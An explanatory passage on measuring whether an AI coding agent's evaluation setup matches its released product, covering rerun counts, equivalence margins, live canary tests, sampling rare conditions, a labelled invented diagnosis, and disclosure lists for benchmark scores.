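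Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator would need about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement. They assume 500 tasks and their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 22%. An agent with more consistent results would need fewer runs.

The cost of the test depends heavily on the tasks. Running 445 tasks three times in each system takes 2,670 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 per attempt on Liu and Han's hard tasks, so the test would cost about $1,070 at that rate. The model averages $11.88 per task on CursorBench at its highest setting, and the test would cost almost $32,000 at that rate.

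Repeated runs cannot replace a varied set of tasks. Ten runs of 45 tasks measure an agent's performance on those 45 fairly precisely, but if none of them involves a resumed session, the runs don't show how well the agent handles resumed sessions.

Running each task several times also helps locate a fault. Suppose a task passes all five runs in the evaluation and fails all five in production. If the agent had an even chance of passing in both systems, a split that extreme in either direction would occur only once in 512 comparisons. If several such tasks share a feature, such as a large codebase, engineers can start by investigating that feature.

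### Showing that two systems are close enough

A result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the test was too small. If three of 45 tasks pass only in the evaluation and three others pass only in production, the measured gap is zero, but its 95% interval extends from about −11 to +11 points. Production could be 10 points worse, and a test this small would be quite likely to miss it.

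To show that the systems are close enough, the team must choose a *margin*, the largest gap it will tolerate, before seeing the results. It then calculates a 90% interval for the gap and checks whether the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether production is worse by more than the margin, and the other tests whether it is better by more than the margin.

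Suppose production scores 1 point lower on 445 tasks, with a flip rate of 13%. The standard error is 1.7 points, so the 90% interval is

$$-1.0 \pm 1.645 \times 1.7 \approx -3.8 \text{ to } +1.8$$

This is close enough if the margin is 5 points. If the margin is 3 points, the result is inconclusive, because production could be almost 4 points worse.

A difference can also be real but tolerable. Liu and Han estimated that, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 0.4 to 3.2 points (90% interval). That interval excludes zero but lies within a 5-point margin.

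The margin should depend on the decision the evaluation supports. If a company uses the evaluation to choose between models that are 3 points apart, it cannot tolerate a 5-point error that affects only one of them. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a similar rule for a system that filters false alarms about leaked passwords and keys. The team wanted fewer false alarms, but it rejected any version whose ability to catch real leaks fell by more than a preset limit.

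Showing that two systems score within a given margin of each other takes slightly more data than detecting a gap of that size. If the systems are equal and 13% of tasks flip, a team needs about 445 tasks for an 80% chance of confirming that they are within 5 points of each other. It needs about 1,240 tasks for a 3-point margin and 2,780 for a 2-point margin.

### Testing the live product

A parity test can be out of date after the next release, so tianpan.co suggests running 20 to 50 simple cases with obvious correct results against the live product every hour and against the evaluation system after every code change. If a case passes in the evaluation but fails in production, the two have probably diverged.

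A working agent has to be almost certain to pass every case. If it passes each of 20 cases 99% of the time, about 18% of the hourly runs will contain a failure, causing about four false alarms a day. Raising the alarm only when the same case also fails an immediate retry would reduce this to about one every three weeks.

A small test set can detect a broken tool but not a modest loss of quality. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that runs 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks a day directly in Claude Code. To be significant, the pass rate has to change by 13.8 percentage points over one day (50 tasks), 4.8 points over a week (350 tasks) or 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 tasks). Testing for a change every day at the 5% significance level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

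These tests have to use the same routing and servers as users' requests. Anthropic runs its continuous evaluations this way partly to catch routing errors, which tests on separate servers would miss.

In a gradual release, the company gives a new version to a small random group of users and compares their errors, cost, latency and complaints with those of users on the old version. The website tianpan.co objects that part of the traffic then runs on a configuration that may never have been evaluated, and recommends testing all the parts together and then switching everyone at once.

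The objection is fair when a company gradually changes one prompt or flag at a time. But switching everyone at once exposes them all to any fault the tests missed. A company can avoid both problems by evaluating the complete release and then gradually giving that exact release to more users. To enforce this, the post usefully suggests alerting an engineer when more than 5% of traffic runs on an unevaluated configuration.

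### Sampling the conditions that averages hide

A severe fault in a rare condition barely changes the overall pass rate. Suppose 2% of work happens in resumed sessions, and a bug lowers the success rate there by 30 points. The overall rate falls by 0.6 points, and a team would need about 28,000 ordinary tasks to detect that drop. If the team tests resumed sessions separately, about 35 tasks are enough, even if the bug raises the flip rate there to 40%.

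| Condition | How to sample it deliberately |
|---|---|
| Old sessions | Leave a session idle past each time limit, then continue for several turns |
| Rare routes | Send tasks directly to each server group, region and type of hardware |
| Long contexts | Start close to the compaction limit, and test again after two or three compactions |
| Particular models | Test every model the product offers, including switches during a conversation |

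To save time, a test build can shorten the idle limit from an hour to a few seconds. Some tests should still wait the full hour, because shortening the limit doesn't change when the server's cache expires.

A team needs to test rare routes directly because random sampling seldom reaches them. Even a large benchmark, for example, would have mostly missed Anthropic's routing error in its early weeks.

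Long sessions may also have a different flip rate. Bjarnason and colleagues excluded compaction from their study of random variation, so their estimates may be too low for an agent that repeatedly summarises its own work. Teams also need long tests to check the servers. Moonshot AI includes a mathematics benchmark with very long answers because it exposes cache errors and damage from compressed weights that shorter tests miss.

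Testing each model separately also prevents a gain for one from hiding a loss for another. After the word-limit incident, Anthropic told its developers to apply any change meant for one model only to that model.

Testing more conditions produces more false alarms. If a team tests 20 conditions at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, it still has about a 64% chance of at least one significant result. It should repeat the test on new tasks before treating such a result as a fault. When combining results across conditions, the team should weight each result by that condition's share of production work. A simple average would give too much weight to rare conditions, which the team has deliberately tested more often than they occur.

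### An invented diagnosis

In this invented example, a company's agent passes 320 of 445 tasks in the replica but only 293 through the released product, with the same model version. Forty-seven tasks pass only in the replica, and 20 pass only in the product. The gap is 6.1 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is too large to plausibly be noise from rerunning the tasks.

The engineers compare the first requests and find that they differ only in the date and the order of two tools. They match the tool order and rerun the 47 tasks that had failed only in the product, and 21 pass. But when they rerun the same tasks on the unmodified product, 20 pass, because many of the original failures were due to chance. The order of the tools evidently makes little or no difference.

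Next, they compare requests from step 20. The product cuts off tool results after 10,000 characters, while the replica allows 30,000. When they send both systems a tool call that prints a long test report, the product cuts off the list of failed tests at the end of the report. Of the 47 tasks that passed only in the replica, 33 had tool results longer than 10,000 characters, compared with 6 of the 20 that passed only in the product.

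That pattern is suggestive, but long results might be more common in projects where the product has some other problem. So the engineers follow GitHub's advice to change one major variable at a time. They change only the character limit and rerun all 445 tasks in both systems. Now 31 tasks pass only in the replica and 28 only in the product. The gap is 0.7 points, with a 90% interval from −2.2 to +3.5, which is inside the 4-point margin the company chose in advance.

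Lowering the replica's limit to 10,000 would also have closed the gap, but users would still have had the weaker agent. With the higher limit, longer results fill the context window sooner, so the company tests long sessions before it releases the change.

### What a published score should disclose

Readers outside the company can't inspect its requests, so they depend on what it publishes with a score. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require disclosure of the model, the harness version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version. They also ask for at least one test that changes something other than the model.

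Zhang and colleagues propose a more detailed "Harness Card", with fields for matters such as time limits, tool errors, memory, retries and permissions. The card has no field for the company hosting the model or for the number of runs, both of which can change how a reader should interpret a score. A fuller list would include:

- The exact model version, its host, the reasoning effort and the sampling settings.
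- The harness release, the system prompt, the tool definitions and any changed defaults.
- The context window, the point at which compaction starts and any memory kept between tasks.
- Limits on steps, time and output, and the rules for retries.
- The machine image, processors, guaranteed memory, kill limit and network access.
- The dataset version, any omitted tasks and the reasons for omitting them.
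- The grader, how the agent's work reaches it, and how the evaluator scored crashes and refusals.
- The number and dates of runs, the flip rate between reruns and a confidence interval.
- Token use, cost and latency, with the prices used.
- Every known difference from the product that users receive.

A company that wants to keep its prompt secret can publish a hash of it. Readers could then tell whether two scores used the same prompt, but not whether a difference between prompts affected the scores.

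To compare models, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of two harnesses. Their experiment used three models and three harnesses, with two runs on 100 tasks. Moving from the simplest harness to the most elaborate raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, and the order of a pair of models reversed in six of nine comparisons.

With a 13% flip rate, 200 paired attempts give a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains from the elaborate harness. But the models were never more than 5 points apart in the same harness, so some of the reversals might disappear in a rerun.
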